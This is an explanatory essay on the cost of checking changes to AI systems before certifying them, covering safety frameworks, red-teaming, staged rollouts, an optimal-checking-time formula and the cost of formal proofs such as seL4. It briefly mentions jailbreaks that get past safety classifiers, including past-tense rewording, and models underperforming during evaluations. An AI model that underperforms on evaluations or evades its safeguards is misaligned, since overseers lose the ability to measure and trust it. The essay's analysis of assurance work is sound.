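# The cost of checking changes to AI systems before certifying them

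## What it means to certify a change to an AI system

Certifying a change to an AI system means deciding, on the record, that the altered system is safe enough for a stated use. A change is any alteration to a system that a developer has deployed or could deploy: new weights, fine-tuning, prompts, tools, safeguards or the software around the model. Assurance is all the work that produces evidence for the decision, and verification overhead is the compute, labor and delay that this work adds to a change. Developers face this overhead often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for judging severe risks, cites more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, with periodic deeper studies to confirm them.

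### How developers build and alter a language model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the program predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and the weights are adjusted slightly after each error. The resulting model has broad knowledge but tends to continue a user's text even when the user wants an answer. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good replies to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and its attempts are scored by a person, another model, or an automatic test, such as whether a program runs. Training then shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints.

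Users interact with a checkpoint only as part of a larger system. The developer gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives before the user's words. The developer may also connect tools, such as web search or a terminal where the model can run code, and adds safeguards. Many of these safeguards are classifiers, smaller models that screen what users type and what the main model writes, and block what looks dangerous. Serving software connects the parts and determines which checkpoint answers which user. Engineers can change any one of these parts without changing the others.

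| Change, from smallest to largest | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Rewrites some of the standing instructions |
| Serving software | Reroutes requests, or stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory |
| Safeguard | Retrains a classifier, or moves the score at which it blocks |
| Tool | Gives the model a new way to act, such as access to the web |
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing checkpoint on further examples |
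| Reinforcement learning | Runs a new round of training on tasks |
| New base model | Pretrains from scratch and repeats every later stage |

This order follows engineering effort, which is a poor guide to risk. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change them, but OpenAI lists it among the changes that can mean an earlier review no longer applies. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards around them and train the model to stop refusing requests.

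### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate is a signed decision, with supporting evidence, that a specific version of an AI system meets a stated claim for a specific use. A complete certificate also states the conditions under which it lapses. It is usually an internal sign-off and seldom a legal document.

"The model is safe" is too vague a claim to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains narrower claims. One is that malicious users cannot get the model to help them cause a severe harm, because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks (inputs that people craft to get around refusals). Another is that monitoring would catch such users before the harm reached an unacceptable scale. Testers can check the first claim by attacking the model and the second by timing how fast detectors and staff respond. The threshold for harm also matters, because evidence that supports a claim at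 a high threshold may not support it at a lower one. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules, sets the threshold for systemic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

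A certificate should specify the exact version and use, including the checkpoint, its safeguards and tools, and its users. One checkpoint may need more than one approval, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. A harder problem is that testers often examine a different version from the one released. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside evaluators early checkpoints, some with fewer safeguards. Starting early saves time, and testing with fewer safeguards can reveal capabilities that the safeguards would hide. But somebody must then argue that the results also apply to the final version, and the certificate is reliable only if that argument is sound.

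OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers evidence from fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators try to draw out bad behavior. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, every covered model goes through automated tests of dangerous capabilities. If the results leave doubt, reviewers can ask for "deep dives", such as red-teaming by human experts or studies in a biology laboratory. OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of what a model can do as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to prompt and equip models after release. A certificate based on a model's inability to do something can therefore become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

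The certificate should therefore state the conditions under which it lapses. The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to the full four-part form. Under it, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For models under the EU's AI Act, the framework lists events that could undermine the justification: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially raise the risk, or a serious incident. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models.

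Fixed deadlines can lead to rushed evaluations. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports on its policy page that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that the extra days improved the tests. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing the work. The longer interval allows for better evidence but means relying on older evidence between rounds.

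Engineers in some safety-critical industries connect claims to evidence in a safety case, a structured argument about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. An AI certificate still depends heavily on the judgment of the people who sign it.

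### Who signs

Most AI certificates today are internal sign-offs under a company's own safety framework, a published policy that names the dangers the company watches for and the precautions each one calls for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit evaluator, found that such policies share features including a timetable for evaluations and provisions for accountability. The main ones are these:

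- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities; an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks; the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report every three to six months.
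- Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets red lines for dangerous capabilities and, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, gained tracked tiers below some of them in September 2026.

The frameworks differ in what a sign-off covers. OpenAI's advisory group reviews a proposed deployment and can recommend going ahead, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. An Anthropic Risk Report covers all the company's public models as of a given date. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed. A modest update to a Claude model may therefore reach the public without a new Risk Report, although the Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant deployment decisions.

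In each case the company writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI both set that threshold and decided that Astra had reached it. The decision was inconvenient for the company because it required stronger safeguards before release.

Outsiders have a growing part in certifying changes to AI systems. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic must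 obtain outside review when a Risk Report both covers models that cross its threshold for automating AI research and leaves important information out of the public version. The reviewers publish their comments but have no veto.

### Three ways to check a change

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that software meets a specification, which is a written, exact statement of what the software must do. For a program that sorts a list, the specification might require that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input. The proof covers every possible input, including those no tester would think to try, but it establishes only what the specification states. If the author forgets to require the same items, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The method suits the conventional software around a model, where an engineer can state requirements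 precisely, such as that no answer reaches a user until the classifier has scored it. Nobody has an equally exact specification for "gives no meaningful help with a weapon", so proofs are of little use for checking the claims that worry people most. Skilled labor has been the main expense, though AI systems that write proofs now replace some of it with compute.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search by people or AI systems for ways to make the assembled system, including its safeguards, fail or cause harm. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but a search that finds nothing shows only that attackers of that skill, with that much time and access, did not find a way in. How long to keep looking depends on what another day of searching is worth. The main cost used to be labor. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages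 between them, access to snapshots of the model over several months, according to its entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Compute is now replacing some of that labor. In October 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for successful attacks. The system it built is automated, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, and the comparison concerned classifiers that guard against biological weapons.

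In a staged rollout, a developer releases a system to successively larger groups, monitors it, and can stop or reverse the release. This tests the system in real use, including on tasks that test designers did not foresee. It can show roughly how often the failures that monitoring can detect occur among the people in each stage, but it cannot rule out failures too rare to appear in a group of that size. The main drawback is that the first users bear the risk of whatever earlier checks missed, while everyone else waits somewhat longer for access. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing the first users. Google did this with Gemini 4 Argon, which it initially withheld from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a trusted-access program named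 Fairwind. Vetted users are less likely to do harm, so their use reveals less about how strangers would misuse the system.

### Checking, waiting and fixing

People who complain about the cost of safety work tend to conflate the costs of checking, waiting and fixing what the checks find. All three appear in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which explains why the company slowed its training that summer. OpenAI had just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

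The checking consisted largely of automated monitors that inspect what models do during training and testing. OpenAI put the monitors' compute use at roughly 20% of the inference compute they monitor, though the share varies a good deal between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gave the figure as "about 20% of compute overhead", which a reader could mistake for a fifth of all the compute the company uses.

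OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account in August. As part of the fixes, staff isolated programs that run untrusted code, cut risky workloads off from the internet and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit. OpenAI said this work came at "great cost" but gave no figure.

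In practice the three overlap. During OpenAI's two-week pause, engineers strengthened the research environment and extended the monitoring, so the pause was as much for repairs as for checks. The three are still worth separating because they have different remedies. Faster tests shorten the wait for results but don't fix a weak network. Repairs are needed because of the fault, whether or not anyone checks for it. A laboratory that never looked would have the same weakness, which might later lead to an incident. Verification overhead therefore includes the checking and the days it adds, but not the repairs. The cost of delay is what is lost for each day that a change waits, whoever bears the loss. When outside testers start on an early checkpoint while training continues, the laboratory may spend more on checking and yet wait less.

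### A laboratory with two changes waiting

A hypothetical laboratory offers one assistant to the public. The assistant runs on a checkpoint that the laboratory approved months ago, behind a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Two changes now await approval. The training team has produced a retrained checkpoint that is better at long programming tasks, using another round of reinforcement learning. The safeguards team has built a new classifier because an outside tester found a jailbreak that gets past the old one. Such updates are part of running a safeguard like this. In 2024, Anthropic described plans for classifiers that it would regularly update with findings from monitoring, bug bounties and red-teaming.

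With an old and a new version of both the checkpoint and the classifier, there are four possible systems, and the laboratory holds a certificate for only one of them, the old checkpoint behind the old classifier. If it tests each new part only with the old version of the other, nobody will have examined the two new parts together. The retrained checkpoint might phrase a dangerous answer in a way that the new classifier fails to recognize, because the classifier learned from the old checkpoint's answers. Engineers could prove that the serving software sends every answer through whichever classifier is in place, and that proof would hold for all four systems as long as the routing code stayed the same. Red-teamers would still have to test whether the classifier makes the right decision. A staged rollout may be the only way to learn how the new checkpoint behaves over thousands of ordinary programming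 sessions.

The effects of delay also differ for each change. Delaying the checkpoint leaves programmers without a better tool and loses the laboratory some revenue, whereas delaying the classifier leaves a known jailbreak open, and the people at risk from it may never have used the assistant.

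## How much checking a single change is worth

A laboratory that has retrained a model can approve the new checkpoint now, check it for longer, or reject it. Approving it now risks releasing a defect. Checking it for longer costs money and delays the improvement for users, while rejecting it loses whatever benefit the change would have brought.

A short formula captures the choice. Suppose the checkpoint has a serious defect with probability q, and that the defect would cause harm H, in dollars, if the laboratory released it. The expected harm is the probability times the size, or qH. Testers find defects at a steady rate, so a defect escapes t days of checking with probability e^(−t/τ). Here e is about 2.718, and τ (tau) is the average number of days that testers need to find a defect of this kind. After τ days, 37% of such defects are still hidden. Checking costs c a day in compute and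 labor, and delay costs d a day. If testers find the defect, the laboratory repairs it or drops the change, which for simplicity costs nothing. The expected cost of checking for t days is then:

qH·e^(−t/τ) + (c + d)·t

Each further day removes about qH·e^(−t/τ)/τ of expected harm and costs c + d. The laboratory should stop when the two are equal, which gives the best checking time:

t* = τ·ln( qH / (τ(c + d)) )

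Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, even the first day of checking costs more than it saves, so the best time to spend on it is zero.

### A worked example

With the illustrative values q = 5%, H = $2 billion, τ = 10 days, c = $1 million and d = $5 million, expected harm without any checking is $100 million. Each day of checking costs $6 million. The first day reduces expected harm by $9.5 million, the fifth by $6.4 million and the sixth by only $5.8 million, so the laboratory should stop after about five days. Any defect would still have a 60% chance of going undetected.

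| Case | Best checking time | Chance that a defect escapes | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 5.1 days | 60% | $91 million |
| Harm ten times larger | 28.1 days | 6% | $229 million |
| Defect half as likely | None | 100% | $50 million |
| Testers twice as fast (τ = 5) | 6.0 days | 30% | $66 million |
| Checking itself free (c = 0) | 6.9 days | 50% | $85 million |
| Delay costs $9 million a day | None | 100% | $100 million |

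Small differences in q greatly change how long the laboratory should check. At 5% it should check for five days, and at 3% or below it shouldn't check at all. Making testing free would lengthen the check by less than two days, because delay accounts for five-sixths of the daily cost. Faster testers help more, because they catch 70% of defects instead of 40% in a check that is only slightly longer.

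A laboratory should reject a change when even the best plan costs more than the change is worth. If the new checkpoint brings in $5 million a day and a successor will replace it after 60 days, it is worth $300 million, which is more than the best plan's cost of $91 million. But if the possible harm were $200 billion, the best check would take 51 days and the total expected cost would be $367 million, so the laboratory should reject the change.

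### Whose losses count

Suppose the $2 billion covers only the company's own losses, from lawsuits, fines and departing customers, and that people outside it would lose another $18 billion. The best checking time is still five days if the company counts only its own losses, but 28 days if it counts everyone's. The expected cost to everyone together is about $631 million if the company stops at five days, compared with $229 million at 28 days. The company can therefore stop about three weeks too soon even if its managers do the arithmetic correctly.

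*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a similar gap for firms that give AI agents access to many of their systems. A breach can spread to customers, partners and critical infrastructure. When outsiders bear part of the loss, the firm in the model deploys at least as much as is best for society, and may deploy more.

Making companies pay for the harm is the obvious remedy, but a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof when its assets are too small to compensate its victims. In the example, a company with $2 billion in assets has no more to lose from a $20 billion accident than from a $2 billion one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses compulsory insurance as a correction. An insurer that prices the risk properly charges the company for the expected loss in advance, but a judgment-proof company has no reason to buy insurance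 unless it is compulsory. In the bargaining model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), increasing the AI provider's liability raises safety investment directly but lowers it indirectly, and the net effect depends on the nature of the costs.

Counting costs to outsiders doesn't always justify a longer check, because outsiders may also bear the cost of delay, as they do with the laboratory's new classifier. If leaving the jailbreak open brings that cost to $9 million a day or more, immediate approval is the better choice under the starting numbers. Companies can also be too restrictive. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of publishing model weights, points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue and usage data whether or not it improves security. It also describes the opposite failure, a company publishing weights to win market share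 while third parties bear the cost of misuse.

### Checks that cannot change the decision

The formula holds only if the laboratory will act on what it finds. If managers intend to release on Friday regardless of what the testers report, each day of checking still costs $6 million and removes no expected harm. Economists define the value of information as the gain from the better decision it allows. With the starting numbers, even a perfect, instantaneous check would be worth at most $100 million, because that is the total expected harm.

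*Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) applies this test to a more routine problem, choosing which language model should handle which tasks on a budget. Better measurements of quality are worth buying only if they change a deployment and that change is worth more than the measurements cost. In one calculation, the missing information was worth about $35,000.

A laboratory can apply the same test by writing down, before a check starts, which result would stop or alter the release. If nobody can name one, the money should go elsewhere, unless the check would inform later decisions. Engineers may still learn from a red-teaming exercise that comes too late to affect this checkpoint's release, such as what to monitor afterward or how fast their testers find problems.

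### What software engineers already knew

Software engineers reached almost the same formula more than forty years ago. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, credit Okumoto and Goel (1980) with first solving the problem of when to release software. Okumoto and Goel considered a program with many faults instead of one possible disaster. Their best release time is (1/b)·ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃), where a is the expected number of faults, b is the rate at which testing finds each one, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of fixing a fault before and after release, and c₃ is the daily cost of testing. If we write τ for 1/b, qH for a(c₂ − c₁) and c + d for c₃, we get the formula above. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, note that c₃ can include the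 cost of late delivery, and that if c₃ is high enough, the cheapest policy is not to test at all.

In 1988 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows turned the calculation into a rule for when to stop testing, which testers reapply as they find bugs. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a short note that reworks their paper, applies the rule to a simulated program with 1,250 bugs, each of which takes 50 days to find on average. If catching a bug before release is worth a fifth of a day's testing, testing should stop after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and 261 left. If each catch is worth a full day, testing should last about 160 days and leave roughly 50 bugs. The expected number left depends on how much each catch is worth and how quickly testing finds bugs, not on how many there were at the start. Similarly, whenever checking a change to an AI system is worthwhile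 at all, the expected harm left at the best stopping point is τ(c + d), or $60 million with the starting numbers, however large the original danger was.

These rules have had little use in practice. Nagaraju and Fiondella describe most of the published formulas as "either unused or untested". They applied one formula to a record of 397 faults, updating it as the faults appeared. Releasing at the formula's first recommendation would have cost about 21% more than releasing on the cheapest possible date. Waiting for another 20 updates would have cut the excess to about 5%. Faults can stop appearing for a while even when some remain, so it is sensible to wait until the recommendation has persisted.

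The theory also changed once companies could send out repairs over the internet. Roy and Bagchi (2004), in *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age*, found that the cheapest plan is then to release before testing ends and continue testing afterwards. Release ends the cost of delay, and users help find the remaining bugs. Much of this applies to an AI model that runs on its developer's own servers, where the developer can replace it, but not to published weights, which nobody can recall. Roy and Bagchi also assume that each bug a customer finds costs a fixed amount, which is reasonable for crashes and lost business but not for a defect that could cause a disaster the first time it appears.

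The largest difference is that testers of ordinary software find hundreds of faults and can estimate their own speed from how often new ones turn up. The 1988 rules assumed that testers knew how quickly faults come to light, and Dalal and Mallows (1990) went on to treat cases where they don't. But someone looking for a single catastrophic defect may find nothing, and then can't tell whether the checkpoint is clean or the search is just slow. One way to estimate τ is to plant known defects and time how long testers take to find them, though planted defects may be easier to find than real ones.

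### Where the assumptions fail

A laboratory can decide how long to check without knowing q exactly, because the expected cost depends only on q's average value. If it thinks 1% and 9% are equally likely, it should act as if q were 5% and check for five days.

Defects that the test cannot find are a more serious problem. The formula implies that enough checking finds everything, but repeating the same test can miss the same defect indefinitely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a model may underperform during evaluations, and that simple rewording, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense, can get past safety training that seemed to work. It concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system might fail. Suppose the laboratory's test cannot detect 40% of serious defects. With the starting numbers, checking can then prevent at most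 $60 million of the expected harm, and the best checking time falls from five days to zero. With the tenfold harm, it falls from 28 days to 23, and $400 million of expected harm remains however long the test runs. In that position, the money is better spent on a different kind of test than on more days of the same one.

According to the note on Dalal and Mallows's rule, fixing one bug often creates others, but the formula treats a defect as gone once testers have found it.

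The formula works least well for irreversible harm. Good and bad outcomes can average out over a company's hundreds of small release decisions, but human extinction can't be averaged out this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, notes that if a release carries even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite. If H is infinite, the best checking time is also infinite, which amounts to rejecting every change. The paper's solution is the British principle that operators should reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The checking time can then be finite, but somebody still has to judge which further precautions are worth their cost.

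Other economists keep the harm finite and calculate how much risk is tolerable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should develop transformative AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. This baseline figure depends on the optimistic assumption that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, and on a 3% discount rate and a particular degree of risk aversion. The threshold applies to the technology as a whole, so the tolerable risk from any single change would be only a small part of it.

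### Whether anyone can do the sum

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are guesses, because there are no past cases to count and no reliable theory from which to derive a probability. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A high estimate among the AI experts was 12% and a low one among the practiced forecasters was close to zero, a difference of at least a hundredfold. Track records don't resolve the disagreement, since by Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation it could take about a hundred million forecasts to detect the error of a forecaster who knows every true probability but never reports one below 1%.

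Such a spread would make the formula nearly useless for catastrophic defects. For the $20 billion harm, the formula gives 28 days of checking if q is 5%, and none if q is one hundred times smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor object specifically to using these numbers in public policy, where a government must justify burdensome restrictions to the people subject to them. They accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. But a laboratory's decision to release a system is only partly private when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, who could reasonably ask for the same justification.

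The usual reply is that a laboratory that sets a two-week deadline for checks has implicitly put a dollar value on the risk, even if no one calculated it. With the same testing speed and daily costs as before, 14 days is the best length for the checks only if the expected harm is about $243 million, such as a 5% chance of losing $4.9 billion or a 12% chance of losing $2 billion. The signer can say whether either estimate is close to what they believe.

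This reply is correct, but it doesn't improve the estimates. The implied price depends on τ, which is uncertain, and a manager may have chosen two weeks out of habit. Working backward is most useful for comparison. If one team's deadline implies a price ten times higher than another's for a similar danger, we can tell that at least one of them is wrong without having a reliable probability of catastrophe.

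### Fixed thresholds instead of a sum

Many safety-critical industries set a limit on risk in advance, so that the decision to release doesn't depend on the cost of delay at the time. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to frontier AI because its dangers are so uncertain and hard to price.

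A limit of this kind is easy to add to the formula. If the chance of an undetected defect must be no more than 1%, a laboratory that starts from 5% needs 16 days of checking, or 39 days if the limit is 0.1%. H, c and d no longer matter, so a company can't shorten the check by pointing to lost revenue or by leaving outsiders out of the sum. But q and τ matter as much as before, so a numerical risk limit doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

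AI companies have mostly avoided the difficulty by setting thresholds for what a model can do, which testers can measure more directly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability is only a proxy for risk, since harm also depends on who uses the model and what defenses exist. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to cover these uncertainties, but company frameworks often lack one.

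Thresholds can also influence the judgment of the people who apply them. Anthropic's earlier policy required costly safeguards, or even a pause, once a model crossed certain capability levels. According to GovAI, the company changed the policy in February 2026 partly because these consequences gave it an incentive not to declare a level crossed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), each Risk Report instead explains whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. If the argument relies heavily on the danger that other developers' systems already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the candor but described the change as "basically giving up on hard commitments". The new rule removes a reason to misreport capabilities,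 but it relies more on the judgment of a company that bears only part of the harm.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines the same choice for a laboratory's whole development program. A ceiling, such as a proposed limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, fixes the danger and lets the delay vary, while a deadline does the reverse. In Gan's scenario, meeting the ceiling means cutting the final model's hazard 57-fold, which would take at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety research. Nobody has measured how productive that research is, and if it proved half as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and a twelve-month limit on delay.

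A laboratory can also combine the two rules. In *Cost-Reliability Optimal Release Policies for Software Systems*, Yamada and Osaki (1985) chose the release time that minimizes cost while meeting a reliability requirement. For the retrained checkpoint, a 1% limit would extend the company's five-day check to 16 days. That would close nearly half the gap between five days and the 28 that everyone's losses would justify, without requiring anyone to agree first on the size of the harm.

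## What it costs to prove software correct

A proof can rule out defects that testing might miss. Klein, Andronick and colleagues illustrate this in *seL4* with a code fragment that divides x by y if x is less than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run every part of the fragment without error. But it divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, or when x = −1 and y = 0. Any tester would spot these cases in a program this short, but nobody can be sure of finding all such cases in a long one. Until recently, proving a long program free of them took years of expert labor.

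### How a proof of software is made

A proof begins with a specification, which for a large program can run to thousands of lines. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. Its specification describes what each operation must do, but not how it must do it. For example, when the kernel chooses which program runs next, the specification requires only that it choose one that is ready to run or let the processor idle.

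The proof also needs a mathematical model of the machine. The seL4 team modeled the C programming language in detail, down to how bytes are stored in memory and what happens when a number grows too large. Their proof is about this model, so it doesn't apply if the real machine behaves differently. The team therefore states that it assumes the compiler, the hardware, the hand-written assembly code and the start-up code are correct.

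The proof script is by far the longest part. It is a series of instructions that guide a theorem prover (a program for building logical arguments) from the model to the specification. The seL4 team wrote its script by hand for the Isabelle/HOL prover. They first proved that a detailed design does only what the specification permits, and then that the C code does only what the design permits. Under the design, for instance, the program with the highest priority runs next, and programs of equal priority take turns. At both stages, the team had to show that every step the more detailed version can take has a matching step in the more abstract one, beginning and ending in matching states.

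Matching the steps was easier than proving the invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first stage. Invariants are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does, such as that no two objects overlap in memory. Proving one takes so much work because the team must show that every operation in the kernel preserves it, including operations that seem unrelated to it.

Finally, a small checker inspects each step of the finished proof and rejects any invalid ones. Klein and colleagues estimate that an independent checker would take only a few hundred lines of code. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the checker, the model and the specification, but not the author of the script, so a developer can safely let an AI system write it.

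### What seL4 cost

The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 of the C lines. The proof was 200,000 lines long when the team first completed it in 2009.

Published figures for the effort range from 2.5 to 25 person-years, mostly because they count different things.

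| Person-years | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | Design, specification, prototype, C code, documentation and testing |
| 11 (12 in another account) | The proof of seL4 itself |
| 9 | Proof tools and libraries, which later projects can reuse |
| 20 | The proof and the tools together |
| 25 | The whole project, including exploratory work and models that the team abandoned |
| 8 to 10 | The team's estimate for a similar kernel, if it did the work again |

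The 2.5 and the 20 add up to 22.5 person-years, and the exploratory work plausibly accounts for the rest of the 25.

A standard estimating tool puts an ordinary kernel of this size, with no assurance, at 4 person-years. The seL4 project took about six times that with all its research included, and about 3.4 times without the reusable tools. Klein and colleagues expected a repeat to take twice as much effort as the ordinary kernel. The tool may underestimate the effort of ordinary development, since a team in Karlsruhe spent about 6 person-years on Pistachio, a comparable kernel with no proof. None of these figures supports the claim that verification takes 25 times as much effort as ordinary development. That claim may come from misreading the 25 person-years, or from the ratio of proof to code, which is about 23 lines to one.

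The proof also exposed 144 bugs in the C code, beyond the 16 that testing, early use and automated code analysis had already found. Many of the 144 were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. Proving the design against the specification led to about 500 changes in the two documents, about half of them to fix faults in the algorithms or the design. Longer testing would have caught some of these bugs and faults too, so the numbers don't measure what proof adds to thorough testing.

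### The price per line

In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein puts the cost of the full 25 person-years at about $700 per line of C, and the cost of the 12 spent on the kernel's own proof at less than $350 per line. Both figures imply roughly $250,000 per person-year. Klein thought the same team could verify similar code for about $230 per line the next time.

*Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 project, gives a slightly higher figure of just under $400 a line. That figure covers designing, writing and proving the kernel, but not the one-off investment in tools. At $250,000 a year, the 13.5 person-years for that work come to $388 a line, so the two accounts agree.

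Both compare these costs with the industry's rule of thumb of about $1,000 a line for conventional high-level certification. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, has seven levels of assurance. Level 6 requires formal proofs about the design, but evaluators use testing and inspection to check that the code matches the design. At $1,000 a line, certifying seL4 to that level would have cost $8.7 million and, in the team's view, provided less assurance than the proof did.

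Klein concedes that the comparison "is not entirely fair". Common Criteria evaluations mostly concern security, whereas the seL4 proof is about whether the kernel meets its specification. The blog post attributes the $1,000 estimate to Green Hills, a company with its own high-assurance kernel. That estimate covered everything from design to the final certificate, but the seL4 figures include no outside evaluation. If the tools and exploratory work are counted, seL4 cost $700 a line rather than $350, so its advantage over the $1,000 estimate is much smaller. Formal proof was competitive at the most expensive end of the market, but Klein concluded that it did not suit "casual software development".

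A developer can also reduce the cost by designing a system so that only a small part of it needs a proof. Klein describes a device that connects one terminal to either of two secret networks and must never let information pass between them. It runs copies of Linux with around a million lines of code each, but the kernel keeps them apart, so the device's security doesn't depend on them working correctly. Only one other component has to be trusted, and it has about 2,000 lines. At $350 a line, a proof of that component would cost about $700,000, while proving a million lines would cost $350 million. The team had not finished the security proof when Klein wrote, so the example shows only a potential saving. An AI laboratory could apply the same idea by isolating the code that sends each answer through a safety classifier from the rest of its serving software.

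### A compiler and a file system

The seL4 proof assumes that the compiler translates C into machine instructions correctly. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved this of their own compiler using the prover Coq, since renamed Rocq. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the makers of Dafny, a programming language for verified software, puts the proofs at eight times the length of the compiler. The compiler has around 10,000 lines and the work took roughly six person-years, or 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4.

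The difference has more to do with the software's structure than with the developers' skill. A compiler is a chain of separate translations, and its developers can prove each one correct largely on its own. Klein notes that microkernels lack this modularity because their parts depend heavily on one another, and expects ordinary applications to be easier to prove correct.

Some of the seL4 researchers tested another way to save labor on BilbyFS, a file system for flash memory. They wrote it in Cogent, a restricted language whose compiler generates C code and a proof that the C matches the Cogent code. People then had to prove only that the Cogent code meets the specification. They did this for two operations totaling 500 lines of code, which needed 7,500 lines of proof, or 15 per line of code. The work took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, about 60% less than seL4.

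That saving is less certain than it looks. According to the blog post, verification effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size. By that rule, a 500-line job should take much less effort per line than an 8,700-line one in any language. The Cogent file systems also used about twice as much processor time as hand-written ones.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argued that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). Cheaper proofs would make it affordable to verify far more software, and the spread of AI-written code would increase the need for verification.

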